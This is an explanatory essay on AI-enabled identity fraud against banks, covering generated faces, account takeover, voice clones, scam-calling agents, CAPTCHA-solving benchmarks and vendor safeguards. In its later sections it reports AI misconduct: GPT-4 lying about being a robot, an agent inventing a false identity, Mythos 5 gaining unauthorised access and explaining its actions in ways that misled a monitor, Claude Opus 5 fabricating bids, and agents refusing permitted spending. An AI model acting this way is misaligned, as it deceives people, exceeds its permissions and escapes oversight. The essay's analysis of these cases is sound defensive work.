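If the software is unsure, the bank may ask an employee to look. Check Point Research says that trained "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, spotted only 41% of AI-generated faces, and ordinary viewers about 30%. The company's regional security chief, quoted in Business Standard, attributes the 41% to "trained experts".

The figures match an experiment in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), although Check Point links to a different paper. Participants saw faces one at a time, for up to ten seconds each, from a pool of 80 real and 80 generated faces, and judged whether each was real. The 63 super-recognisers, who had received no training, flagged 41% of the generated faces, and two groups of ordinary participants flagged 31% and 30%.

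Gray and colleagues then gave new participants about five minutes of training in spotting flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Trained super-recognisers flagged 64% of the generated faces and trained ordinary participants 51%. Check Point's wording therefore obscures the most useful result for a bank, that very brief training helped.

These percentages leave out the real faces that participants wrongly called fake, so someone who called every face fake would score 100%. When Gray and colleagues took these errors into account, untrained super-recognisers did no better than chance. Untrained ordinary participants did worse than chance, because they were more likely to call a real face fake than a generated one. Training brought ordinary participants only up to chance, and only trained super-recognisers could reliably tell real faces from generated ones.

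A bank employee can check the document, the video and the rest of the application, not just a single photograph. But the training depended on visible flaws, and newer generators may leave fewer of them. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, a study of celebrity pictures made with ChatGPT, suggests that even knowing the face may not help much. The study suggests that ChatGPT probably reproduces famous people best because it has learned from more pictures of them. Ana's face may be harder to imitate, but the employee has never met her and can't compare the image with a face they remember.

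### Genuine people who hand over the account

Suppose a stranger pays Ana's neighbour Luis to open an account and hand over the login. Luis would pass even a perfect identity check, because he is who he says he is.

Criminals can buy accounts at banks, financial technology companies and cryptocurrency exchanges that have already passed identity checks, according to Check Point research reported by Business Standard. Check Point says that some of these accounts passed with a fake AI identity. Someone who buys such an account skips the opening checks. Check Point sells security products and has an interest in describing a large threat, so its report is better evidence that this market exists than of its size.

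The bank can watch for a sudden change after the account opens, such as a new device, a new phone number and a large transfer within a few days. It can then ask for another face comparison before releasing the money. That would stop a buyer who can't reach Luis, but not one who pays him to repeat the comparison. The same signs appear when an honest customer replaces a lost phone while travelling.

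They might appear if Ana lets an AI agent use her account, too, and the bank can't easily distinguish her assistant from Luis's buyer.

The bank knows who Luis is, which it wouldn't if he were an impostor. It can warn him when he applies that lending an account may make him responsible for someone else's crime, and investigators can find him later. This should deter people who think they are doing a harmless favour, but it will do less to deter someone who is desperate for money or under threat.

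### Applications that no single bank can see

A bank that rejects an impostor may never learn that the same person applied to twenty other banks that week. This matters because even a very good check fails if someone can try it often enough. Suppose a bank's checks accept a fraudulent application 0.1% of the time, and someone submits 10,000:

Expected successes = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. A person typing each application by hand might give up long before the 10,000th attempt, but software that fills in the forms makes it much easier to continue.

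If the bank links applications, they are no longer independent, because an earlier failure can reduce a later application's chance of success. Suppose the bank blocks a device after five failures and the fraudster has 20 devices. The fraudster then gets about 100 attempts and, with a 0.001 chance of success on each, can expect 0.1 successes. The bank can also link applications by face, comparing each new applicant with people it has already rejected, and by document, looking for the same number or picture under different names.

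Linking applications that come from the same device can wrongly connect honest applicants, since a family may share one tablet and dozens of people may apply from the same library computer. Searching for repeated faces finds nothing if the fraudster presents a different generated face each time. It therefore makes sense for a bank to use several kinds of link.

Attempts may also depend on each other in a way that helps the fraudster. If a type of forgery has a 0.1% chance of exploiting a blind spot in the software, and someone uses it 10,000 times, either every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The average is still 10 successes, but the bank faces a small risk of very large losses instead of a steady series of small ones. Linking applications helps here too, because the bank can stop accepting similar ones once it discovers a forgery.

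If the fraudster spreads the original 10,000 independent attempts evenly over 100 banks, they can still expect to open 10 accounts. Each bank receives 100 attempts, of which an average of 0.1 succeed, so about 90 of the banks will see no successful fraud and may reasonably conclude that their checks are working.

Banks could share information about suspicious devices, faces and documents, but a shared list would also spread mistakes. If an impostor has used someone's details at twenty banks, the victim's name may already be on the list when they first apply for an account themselves. Banks would need to record which parts of an application were suspicious and give people a quick way to correct the record. Privacy law may also restrict what banks can share, especially images of faces.

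Organisations can share one identity check instead of each running their own. According to GAO, the US government launched Login.gov in 2017 to give federal agencies a single sign-on system that verifies users' identities. A shared service can detect fraud attempts that separate organisations would miss, and it can afford better checks. But if it accepts an impostor, every organisation that relies on it may accept them too.

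### Why stricter checks shut out honest customers

A bank could respond to all of this by rejecting anyone who looks slightly suspicious. The trouble is that most applicants are honest. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 applications, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its checks flag 95% of the frauds and wrongly flag 2% of honest applicants:

Frauds flagged = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

Frauds that pass = 10,000 − 9,500 = 500

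Honest applicants flagged = 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

Share of flagged applicants who are fraudsters = 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 19,800) ≈ 32%

If the bank rejected everyone it flagged, it would turn away 19,800 honest applicants to stop 9,500 fraudulent ones. About two in three flagged applicants are honest, even though the checks are right about the great majority of people.

Suppose the bank then makes its checks stricter, so that they catch 99% of frauds but wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants.

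| Setting | Frauds that pass | Honest applicants flagged | Fraudsters among those flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Stricter | 100 | 49,500 | 17% |

The stricter setting stops 400 more frauds but flags 29,700 more honest people, or about 74 for each additional fraud it stops. This may be worthwhile if people who are flagged only have to spend another minute on camera, but it is much harder to justify if the bank refuses them an account.

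The share of flagged applicants who are fraudsters depends on how common fraud is. Veriff, an identity verification company, says one in 20 attempts in financial services is fraudulent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics top consumer choice to fend off AI fraud in finance*. At that rate, about 71% of the applicants flagged at the original setting would be fraudsters. Veriff's figure may not apply to a given bank, so the bank needs to estimate its own fraud rate before deciding how to treat flagged applicants.

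The 2% false alarm rate may also be optimistic outside a laboratory. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on images of 634 volunteers taken with three smartphone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. Seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% on every phone under office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers. Only four did so when an app took the picture without staff guidance, and only one did in low light.

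From these results, Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical system rejecting 1.4% of genuine users under office lighting would reject 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in low light. The app's pictures also had warmer lighting, so the lack of a helper may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who open accounts at home in the evening have no helper and often have poor light.

Rejection rates also depended on the phone. One system rejected no genuine users on any phone under office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A bank that became stricter about suspicious images could therefore refuse genuine customers because of their phone or lighting. It would do better to let customers retake the picture in better light a limited number of times, then offer a branch visit or a review by a trained employee who can consider other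 evidence.

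## How can an impostor get into an account that already exists?

Even if Ana's bank becomes very good at catching people who apply for accounts in her name, an impostor can still try to take over the one she opened years ago.

### What an old account is worth

A new account opened under a false name is empty, and the bank has reason to watch it closely. Ana's account holds her savings and perhaps an approved overdraft. It also has a payment history, so if she once paid a builder $9,000, another large payment looks less odd than it would from a new customer. A hijacked account in an open-source project, such as the Linux project Fedora, likewise comes with the reputation its owner built.

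Ana may notice the impostor, who therefore has to act quickly. According to the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), criminals wire the money out quickly, often to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets. When they have tricked the owner into giving up login details, they nearly always change the password too, which locks the owner out. The FBI received more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million. That is about $51,000 per complaint, although the total includes businesses, and people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. The notice does not attribute these losses to AI.

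### What the bank tests at login

Banks recognise returning customers by several kinds of proof, and an impostor can trick customers into giving up some kinds much more easily than others.

| Method | What the bank tests | Can an impostor talk Ana into handing it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret she knows | Yes, aloud or on a false website |
| One-time code | Control of her phone or a code-generating app | Yes, while the code is valid |
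| Voice recognition | Similarity to an earlier recording | There is no need, since her voice is not secret |
| Device recognition | Signs of a familiar phone or browser | Not directly, but she may approve a new device |
| Passkey | A secret key that her device holds | Not the key itself, but she may approve a new one |

The authentication volume of NIST's guidelines requires a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof. A longer password is harder to guess, but Ana can read it out to an impostor just as easily.

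One-time codes have the same weakness. An impostor can phone Ana, claim to work for her bank's fraud department and ask for the code. A code sent by text message may remain valid for ten minutes, which is long enough for that conversation. Guessing the code is far less likely to work. Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts before the bank must disable the method, so the chance of guessing a six-digit code is about 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

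Codes sent by text message carry a further risk, because someone may have moved Ana's number to another SIM card. The guidelines therefore restrict codes sent over the telephone network, and a bank that follows the guidelines must warn Ana of the risk and offer an alternative. The guidelines also rule out login prompts that Ana only has to approve, because some people approve one just to stop repeated prompts.

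Banks often recognize a device by a cookie, a small piece of data that the bank stores in the customer's browser. If the bank doesn't recognize the browser, it has reason to ask for more proof. Even if it does, somebody else may be using Ana's laptop, and the guidelines do not accept "remember my browser" features as a substitute for logging in.

### Why a passkey resists a false website

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It works like this:

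1. When Ana sets up the passkey, her phone creates a key pair for the bank's web address. The phone keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
2. When she logs in, the bank sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the phone the address of the site she is visiting, and the phone looks for a key that belongs to that address.
4. Ana unlocks the key with her fingerprint or PIN, and the phone uses it to sign the challenge.
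5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose Ana follows a link to a convincing copy of the bank's site. The copy has a different address, so at step 3 her phone finds no key for it. The criminals can forward a genuine challenge from the bank, but the browser still passes on the false site's address. Even if the copy fools Ana, she has nothing to give them. If she had typed in a one-time code instead, they could have forwarded it to the bank, because the six digits contain no information about where she typed them.

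Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the customer's vigilance. The FBI warns that multifactor authentication will not protect someone who lands on a fraudulent login page. This warning is accurate for codes but too broad if it includes passkeys.

Passkeys have limits, too. Many sync through a cloud account so that they work on all of a customer's devices, so that account must also be secure. A passkey also can't stop Ana from logging in to the real bank and sending money to a criminal who has deceived her. And it adds little protection if the bank still accepts her old password and a text message, because the impostor will use those instead.

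### Claiming to have lost the phone

If Ana loses her phone, her bank needs a way to let her back into her account without it. An impostor can pose as Ana and claim to have lost the phone.

Suppose a bank's passkey login stops every impostor, but its account recovery process lets in one impostor in 200. If 10,000 impostors say they have lost their phones, 50 of them get in, and a better passkey would not change that number.

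Account recovery is weakest when it relies on personal facts such as a date of birth or a former address. For accounts with two-factor login, Temoshok and colleagues require one of three stronger methods. Ana can provide two recovery codes obtained in different ways, such as one she printed earlier and one the bank sends to a registered address. She can provide one code and log in with whatever proof she still has. Or she can repeat the identity proofing, which means an impostor would face the document and face checks again.

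However, the guidelines let an organisation use its own method, such as a conversation with an employee, if it analyses the risk and documents the method. Telephone support could therefore undo much of the protection. The employee's job is to help people who can't log in. Honest callers who have just lost a phone may well be flustered and forget a detail, so an employee who refuses every caller like this will mostly be turning away real customers.

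Recovery also favours whoever registered the contact details, as Alvarado found at his college.

An AI assistant that can read Ana's email can also receive her recovery codes. If it is locked out of her bank account during a task, it may reset her password without asking her. Nobody has stolen anything, but Ana may have meant only to let the assistant sort her messages. The bank's records will show that she recovered the account herself.

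### Cloned voices

An employee on the support line has probably never spoken to Ana, so the caller needs a plausible human voice but doesn't have to sound like her. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants heard 16 short openings of scam calls, half recorded by people and half generated with generic AI voices. Participants classified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when wrong. But the clips came from just two people and two AI voices, so other voices might have given quite different results.

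People did better in other experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies of voice clones found human accuracy between 60% and 80%. Even at 80%, an employee's judgment would be a poor basis for refusing callers. Suppose one caller in 1,000 uses an AI voice, and the employee correctly judges 80% of AI voices and 80% of honest callers. The employee would suspect about 250 honest callers for every AI voice caught.

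Training may help less with voices than it did with faces. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

Resemblance to Ana's voice matters when a person or program compares the caller with a recording of her. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people and asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs with a genuine clip and a clone of the same speaker, 100% of pairs with two genuine clips of one person, and 11% of pairs with clips of two people with similar voices. A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and identified 61% of the clones as AI.

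*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found clones less convincing. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone to be the same speaker in 59% of responses. They accepted another genuine recording of that speaker only 69% of the time, so the task was probably harder. They accepted a different real speaker 26% of the time. In both studies, a clone did somewhat worse than the real person and much better than a stranger.

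*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique imprints. It recommends considering synthetic speech, wherever plausible, as an explanation for why two recordings sound alike. A bank investigating a disputed call should do the same.

Cloned voices can also fool software. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used three systems to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, with 20 minutes of speech from each person. Their speaker-verification model accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three systems. They had set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, but that rate, like the false match rate for faces, measures only how often the model accepts strangers who aren't imitating the customer.

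The abstract describes the verification systems as commercial, but the methods section describes a research model that the team trained. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) adds that the experiment did little to test how a real audio channel would distort a cloned voice. A bank's product might therefore detect clones better on an actual phone call. But the survey also describes newer cloning systems that need only seconds of speech.

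A bank could add a detector for synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues measured one by its equal error rate, which is the share of fakes it accepts when set to reject the same share of genuine recordings. The rate was 0.83% for fakes from the systems used in training and 24.84% for fakes from eight other systems. At the higher rate, the bank would reject about a quarter of honest callers and accept about a quarter of fakes. Background noise was a more manageable problem than new voice generators. It raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought the rate down to 2.55%.

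NIST's guidelines forbid using voice comparison for authentication. In PYMNTS's *The Next Fraud Frontier Is the Impostor Who Passes Every Check* (2026), Tim Joslyn, technology chief of the payments company Paymentology, says voice authentication has already failed. His company co-produced the research behind the article and has an interest in selling alternatives. The experiments give banks little reason to grant access to an account on voice alone, though they don't show that every bank's system fails.

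### An agent on the phone

A caller also has to hold a conversation and operate the bank's website. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether an AI agent could do both. Their agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attempted five scams on real services, five times each, while a person played a trusting victim. It succeeded in 9 of the 25 runs (36%), with success rates for individual scams ranging from 20% to 60%. A successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average.

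The bank transfer worked once in five attempts, and the successful run took 183 seconds and cost $2.51. If each failed attempt cost the same, the expected cost per success, including failures, would be about $12.55 ($2.51 ÷ 0.2), which is still far less than the losses people report to the FBI.

More importantly, the experiment did not test persuasion. The person playing the victim was there to cooperate, so the experiment shows that the agent could use stolen login details, but not that it could obtain them from a suspicious customer. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), published a month earlier, came closer to testing this. Participants played company employees and took calls without knowing that the callers were AI, and each new group received stronger warnings about unfamiliar callers. Bhatti and colleagues describe the system's success rate in obtaining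 sensitive information as substantial. But the information was given to participants for the experiment, and they might have been more careful with their own savings.

Two later studies did not repeat the bank transfer, so the 20% figure still describes a model from 2024. *ScamAgents* (2025) simulated scam conversations without real victims, and Bhatti and colleagues tested listeners rather than agents. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and a current agent would probably make fewer such mistakes. Banks' defences and AI companies' safeguards have also changed, so today's rate is hard to guess.

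### What better protection costs

When someone phones the bank as Ana, the employee can hang up and call the number on file. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the bank no longer treats the voice as proof. It fails if the impostor has taken over Ana's number or recently changed the one on file, and it doesn't help the real Ana if that number belongs to the phone she lost in the lake. The FBI likewise advises customers to hang up on anyone who claims to be calling from their bank, verify the bank's number and call it themselves.

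The bank can also delay payments to new payees, which gives Ana time to see a warning. Suppose customers make 100,000 first payments to payees in a month, 50 of them fraudulent, and a one-day delay lets the owners stop half of the frauds. The bank prevents 25 frauds but delays 99,950 honest payments, or about 4,000 for each fraud it stops. If it delays only payments made within a week of an account recovery, it might hold up 2,000 payments, including 40 of the frauds. It would then stop 20 frauds and delay 1,960 honest payments, or 98 for each fraud it stops. The narrower rule seems much better to me, although it would still delay a customer who has just recovered an account after replacing a phone and has to pay a deposit today.

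Stricter recovery will also shut out some honest customers, especially people who have lost their phone, their documents and their recovery codes. Temoshok and colleagues also require the organisation to notify the customer after every recovery and to support at least two notification addresses. These notices take little effort to send and give Ana a chance to object, provided the impostor hasn't already replaced both addresses.

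Finally, the bank can keep checking after login. It can monitor how fast Ana types, which device she uses, where she is and when she normally pays her bills. If something looks wrong, it can ask the user to log in again. This can catch an impostor who has the right password, but it requires the bank to collect a detailed record of Ana's habits. The guidelines require an assessment of the privacy risks and do not accept these signals in place of a password or key.

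### When the customer's own agent logs in

Behavioural monitoring often checks for signs of automation, such as a form completed within a second. Those signs become less useful when honest customers also use agents.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 logins, of which 1,000 are takeovers by software. Its monitoring flags 90% of automated sessions and 0.5% of human ones. If all the honest customers log in themselves, the bank flags 900 takeovers and 4,995 honest sessions, so about one alert in seven is real. Now suppose agents carry out 10% of the honest sessions:

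Honest sessions flagged = (99,900 × 0.9) + (899,100 × 0.005) ≈ 94,400

Share of alerts that are takeovers = 900 ÷ (900 + 94,400) ≈ 0.9%

The monitoring still recognises automation as well as before, but only about one alert in 106 now involves a takeover. If the bank ignores signs of automation to avoid annoying these customers, it loses a way to detect criminals' software. Criminals can also make their software harder to spot. Joslyn says behavioural checks are becoming less effective because automated systems are learning to imitate human timing, and that behaviour that looks ordinary in exactly the same way each time can be a sign of a machine.

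Ana's own record also becomes less informative. If she pays bills from her phone on Sundays and her assistant pays them from a data centre at any hour, a stranger's login from another data centre no longer looks unusual.

A bank could give agents a separate login with limits that Ana has set, which is a form of verifiable delegation. It could then check the agent's actions against those limits and keep looking for automation in sessions that are supposed to be Ana's. PYMNTS describes a related approach for cards, in which a payment credential specifies what a customer or an agent may use it for. The bank would still need to confirm that Ana herself is present before it changed her recovery address or paid a large sum to a new payee. Temoshok and colleagues warn that the token an application uses to act for a customer does not show that the customer is there, and it may remain valid long after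 she has left. A fresh fingerprint check on her passkey is better evidence, but the agent would have to wait for her to complete it on her phone.

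## How much of an identity fraud can an AI agent carry out alone?

An agent that is applying in Ana's name without her knowledge can't wait for her to complete a fingerprint check, as her own assistant can. Unless a person is helping, the agent itself has to find out about Ana, fill in forms, pass tests meant to exclude machines, produce evidence of identity and keep up a conversation.

The evidence on these jobs comes from real services, simulations, and companies' accounts of what criminals did with their products. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because a simulated website accepts whatever it was built to accept.

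### Finding facts and filling in forms

Criminals already use AI to sort personal data. Anthropic's August threat report (2025) describes a member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum who used its AI model Claude to turn stolen browsing records into profiles of the victims. The forum member was showing off the profiles, which doesn't prove they were accurate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes much more autonomous work in cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one theft, criminals took login data belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In the hacking operations that Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken, so an agent working alone would also have to decide whose data was worth having.

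Filling in forms is a more ordinary skill. According to *AgentBay* (2025), the best agent in February 2025 completed 61.7% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of everyday errands on realistic websites, while people completed 78%. Agents completed only 14% two years earlier, so 61.7% probably understates what they can do now.

Many of the remaining obstacles are trivial. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues watched an agent try to pay on a page where a cookie notice covered the card fields. The button to dismiss the notice was partly off the screen, so the agent had to zoom out, click it, zoom back in and look for the fields again.

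### Tests that are supposed to exclude machines

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people apart from software. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes a test in which the model asked a worker on a hiring site to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 denied it and claimed to have a vision impairment. This was evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but it relied on the worker to solve the puzzle.

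Two years later, agents were attempting the puzzles themselves. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, fell well short of that. In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had passed a check on a live website while doing a task for a user, ticking a box to confirm that it was not a robot. The tick itself proves little, because such checks mostly assess the browser and its behaviour and may never show a puzzle.

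In *AgentBay*'s tests, agents working alone failed to handle 36% of CAPTCHAs. In September 2026, Zhang, Fan and colleagues published *CaptchaArena*, a more detailed test that gave people and AI models the same 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. The models saw screenshots, controlled a mouse and keyboard, and had at most 15 steps per puzzle.

| Who or what attempted the puzzles | Solved |
|---|---:|
| People (two annotators) | 94.1% |
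| Small open model, after training on such puzzles | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% |
| The same small open model, before training | 11.4% |

The averages combine very different results on different puzzles. All three commercial models passed every test that required holding down a button for a few seconds. No model solved more than 22.5% of the puzzles that required adding up dice, while people solved 83%.

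The small model's score before training is also misleading, because much of what looked like poor vision was a failure to submit an answer. Only about a fifth of its attempts ended with a submitted answer, even counting the four puzzle types that submit automatically. It averaged 56.6% on those four types and close to zero on the other sixteen.

Training largely fixed that, but the improvement did not carry over well to other puzzles. The trained model solved only 20% of a separate collection that includes puzzle types from real websites. A website may therefore regain some protection by changing its puzzles.

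Extra attempts help an agent less than one might expect. After the first stage of its training, the small model solved 70.5% of puzzles with one attempt and 86% with five. If every attempt had independently had a 70.5% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 99.8% of puzzles (1 − 0.295⁵). The model evidently fails some puzzles nearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues did not test live services, and their models' simple mouse actions can't reproduce the natural hand movements that some websites check for. Claude Sonnet 4 was more than a year old by then, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models could do.

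The one well-documented attempt by a much stronger model on a live site was by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was trying to sign up for a service. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that a CAPTCHA stumped the model. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that it spent so long comparing pictures that the puzzle expired. It did eventually pass, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*. A CAPTCHA can still slow down a strong agent, which matters if someone wants thousands of accounts, but a service that relies on one to guarantee that an applicant is human is taking a considerable risk.

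### Identity evidence and conversation

Passing a bank's document and live-face checks takes much more than solving a puzzle. Some commercial systems accepted fakes in the US government's tests, but people prepared those attacks.

Anthropic reports that criminals have used AI to build services that supply synthetic identities. This suggests that people will pay for such identities, but it doesn't show that an agent can assemble one and get it past a bank without help. Producing evidence of identity is the part of identity fraud with the largest gap between what is claimed and what has been measured.

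Agents have done better at conversation, although the person playing the victim in Fang and colleagues' scam calls was meant to cooperate. Anthropic also found Claude writing for people who held remote jobs under false identities and apparently could not communicate professionally in English, but those people ran the schemes themselves.

### Agents with money to earn or spend

An agent that commits fraud alone has to pursue money through many steps without losing track of the goal. This ability is easier to test on legitimate money-making tasks.

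In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic reports that the business started to make money during a second phase. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had set up the shop, so Claude had customers and stock without first having to pass a bank's identity check.

Cesarano and colleagues offered eleven agents a prepaid card holding $5, along with the cardholder's name, address and phone number, and told them to spend the money however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate it to charity.

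The reasons for refusing varied. One agent said that it had no personal desires or use for purchases. Another treated the message as a security incident and advised the researchers to freeze the card. A third wrongly concluded that the card was stolen. That mistake was not unreasonable, because an agent given a stranger's card details usually can't tell whether the stranger agreed to their use. Anthropic's browser agent cited a rule against entering card details even with permission.

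Even the agents that accepted the money needed some help. One asked the researchers to complete the checkout, and another filled in the donation form but asked for permission before pressing the final button. An impostor could give that permission, so asking for it is better at catching an agent's mistakes than at stopping a user who intends fraud.

The researchers wrote the paper partly as a joke, for a humorous computer science conference, and one agent guessed this because it could read their draft. Eleven trials are too few to establish how often agents refuse. But they show that the result depends on the product as well as the company, since one version of OpenAI's coding agent refused the card and a later version accepted it.

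### When a form asks for a real name

None of those agents had to lie about who it was. Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a simulation in which one did. He told two agents to make money "by any means necessary". Each had a budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Every $100 they earned would buy a million more tokens, and they would "die" if they ran out. A second AI model simulated the internet by making up the web pages and emails the agents received.

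One agent, which started with a million tokens, invented a name, birth date, US address, phone number and education when a work platform asked for its real name and identity. It also claimed work experience it couldn't support when applying for a $120 spreadsheet job, but it earned nothing. The other agent, which started with only 10,000 tokens, kept reminding itself to remain lawful and also earned nothing.

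Two runs can't show that a bigger token budget makes an agent less honest. The agent with fewer tokens avoided long tasks to save them, so it had fewer chances to lie. A better experiment would give many agents at each budget the same identity form and count how many lied.

Chopra didn't tell either agent to use a false identity, though "by any means necessary" comes close to permitting it. Both agents also concluded early on that they were in a simulation. If the first agent believed that, it may have thought inventing a person was harmless.

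Mythos 5 caused harm in the real world despite a similar belief. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and gave them access. Mythos 5 was trying to solve its exercise when it registered the account that required the CAPTCHA. Nobody had told it to use a false identity, but when it failed to meet one of the sign-up requirements, it found a way around it and carried on.

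Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. So if an agent says a false identity is only pretend, that is weak evidence that it would behave better on a real website.

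The task was to attack a computer system, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that protect Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those rates are for hacking and don't measure how often an agent would give a false name to open an account.

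Agents may also deceive for money without using anyone's identity. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a simulated competition between vending businesses, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals. Its only instruction was to make more money than the other models.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse fraudulent requests, but a fraud can consist of requests that each look ordinary. The job applicants with false identities asked Claude to summarise a career or suggest a plausible home town, as a novelist might. A model that refused all such requests would be much less useful to honest users and would barely hinder a fraudster who can write a biography by hand.

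The company can also watch how its customers use the model. One invented biography means little, but dozens from one customer, followed by dozens of applications, would be good reason to investigate. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to belong to deceptive employment schemes.

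AI companies sometimes ban fraudsters before they do any harm. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a North Korean group that created four accounts. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a request. But threat reports cover only the users a company has caught, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases are notable rather than typical, so these reports can't show what share of fraudsters avoid detection.

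Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three hacking incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that described the environment as simulated. A monitor for identity fraud should therefore check what an agent submits to a real website, whatever reasons the agent gives.

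Finally, an AI company can check who its customers are. OpenAI announced in 2025 that organisations might have to verify themselves with a government-issued ID to use some of its advanced models through its API. This should make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, though the check has the same weaknesses as a bank's identity check.

Stricter identity checks at sign-up also do not stop criminals from using a stolen login. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a genuine customer, so stricter checks would not have prevented this account takeover, a problem banks also face.

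### Why openly released models escape most of this

Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't monitor requests or ban the user. The developer may have trained the model to refuse fraud, but the user can retrain it to comply, and the developer can't recall the copy.

In the CAPTCHA experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small, openly released model on 12,000 examples, which raised the share of puzzles it solved from 11.4% to 70.5%. That was slightly above the best commercial model in their comparison. They did this for research, on puzzles they hosted themselves. A general-purpose model's poor score is therefore little reassurance if someone can train a similar model for the one step it gets wrong.

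A bank's own checks still apply whichever model the fraudster uses, which is a good reason for the bank not to rely on AI companies to keep fraudulent agents away from its sign-up page.

### One weak step

Suppose a fraud has five steps and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all five is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Now suppose the agent completes four of the steps as before but manages the fifth, perhaps a live face check, only 5% of the time:

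0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

If a person takes over that step and always succeeds, the chance becomes:

0.9⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.66, or 66%

These rates are invented, and real steps are rarely independent. For example, an odd document may make a bank employee check the applicant's face more closely. But the calculation shows why an agent that is good at most steps of a fraud may still rarely succeed alone, and why a little human help can raise its success rate so much. In 1,000 attempts, the agent would succeed about 33 times alone and about 656 times with help.

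In *AgentBay*'s experiments, letting a person take over when the agent got stuck raised success rates to over 95%, and the person needed 15 to 30 seconds on average. *AgentBay* presents a system built for such takeovers, so its results may overstate the benefit. At 30 seconds per attempt, a person could help with all 1,000 attempts in a little over eight hours, or about 46 seconds of work per success.

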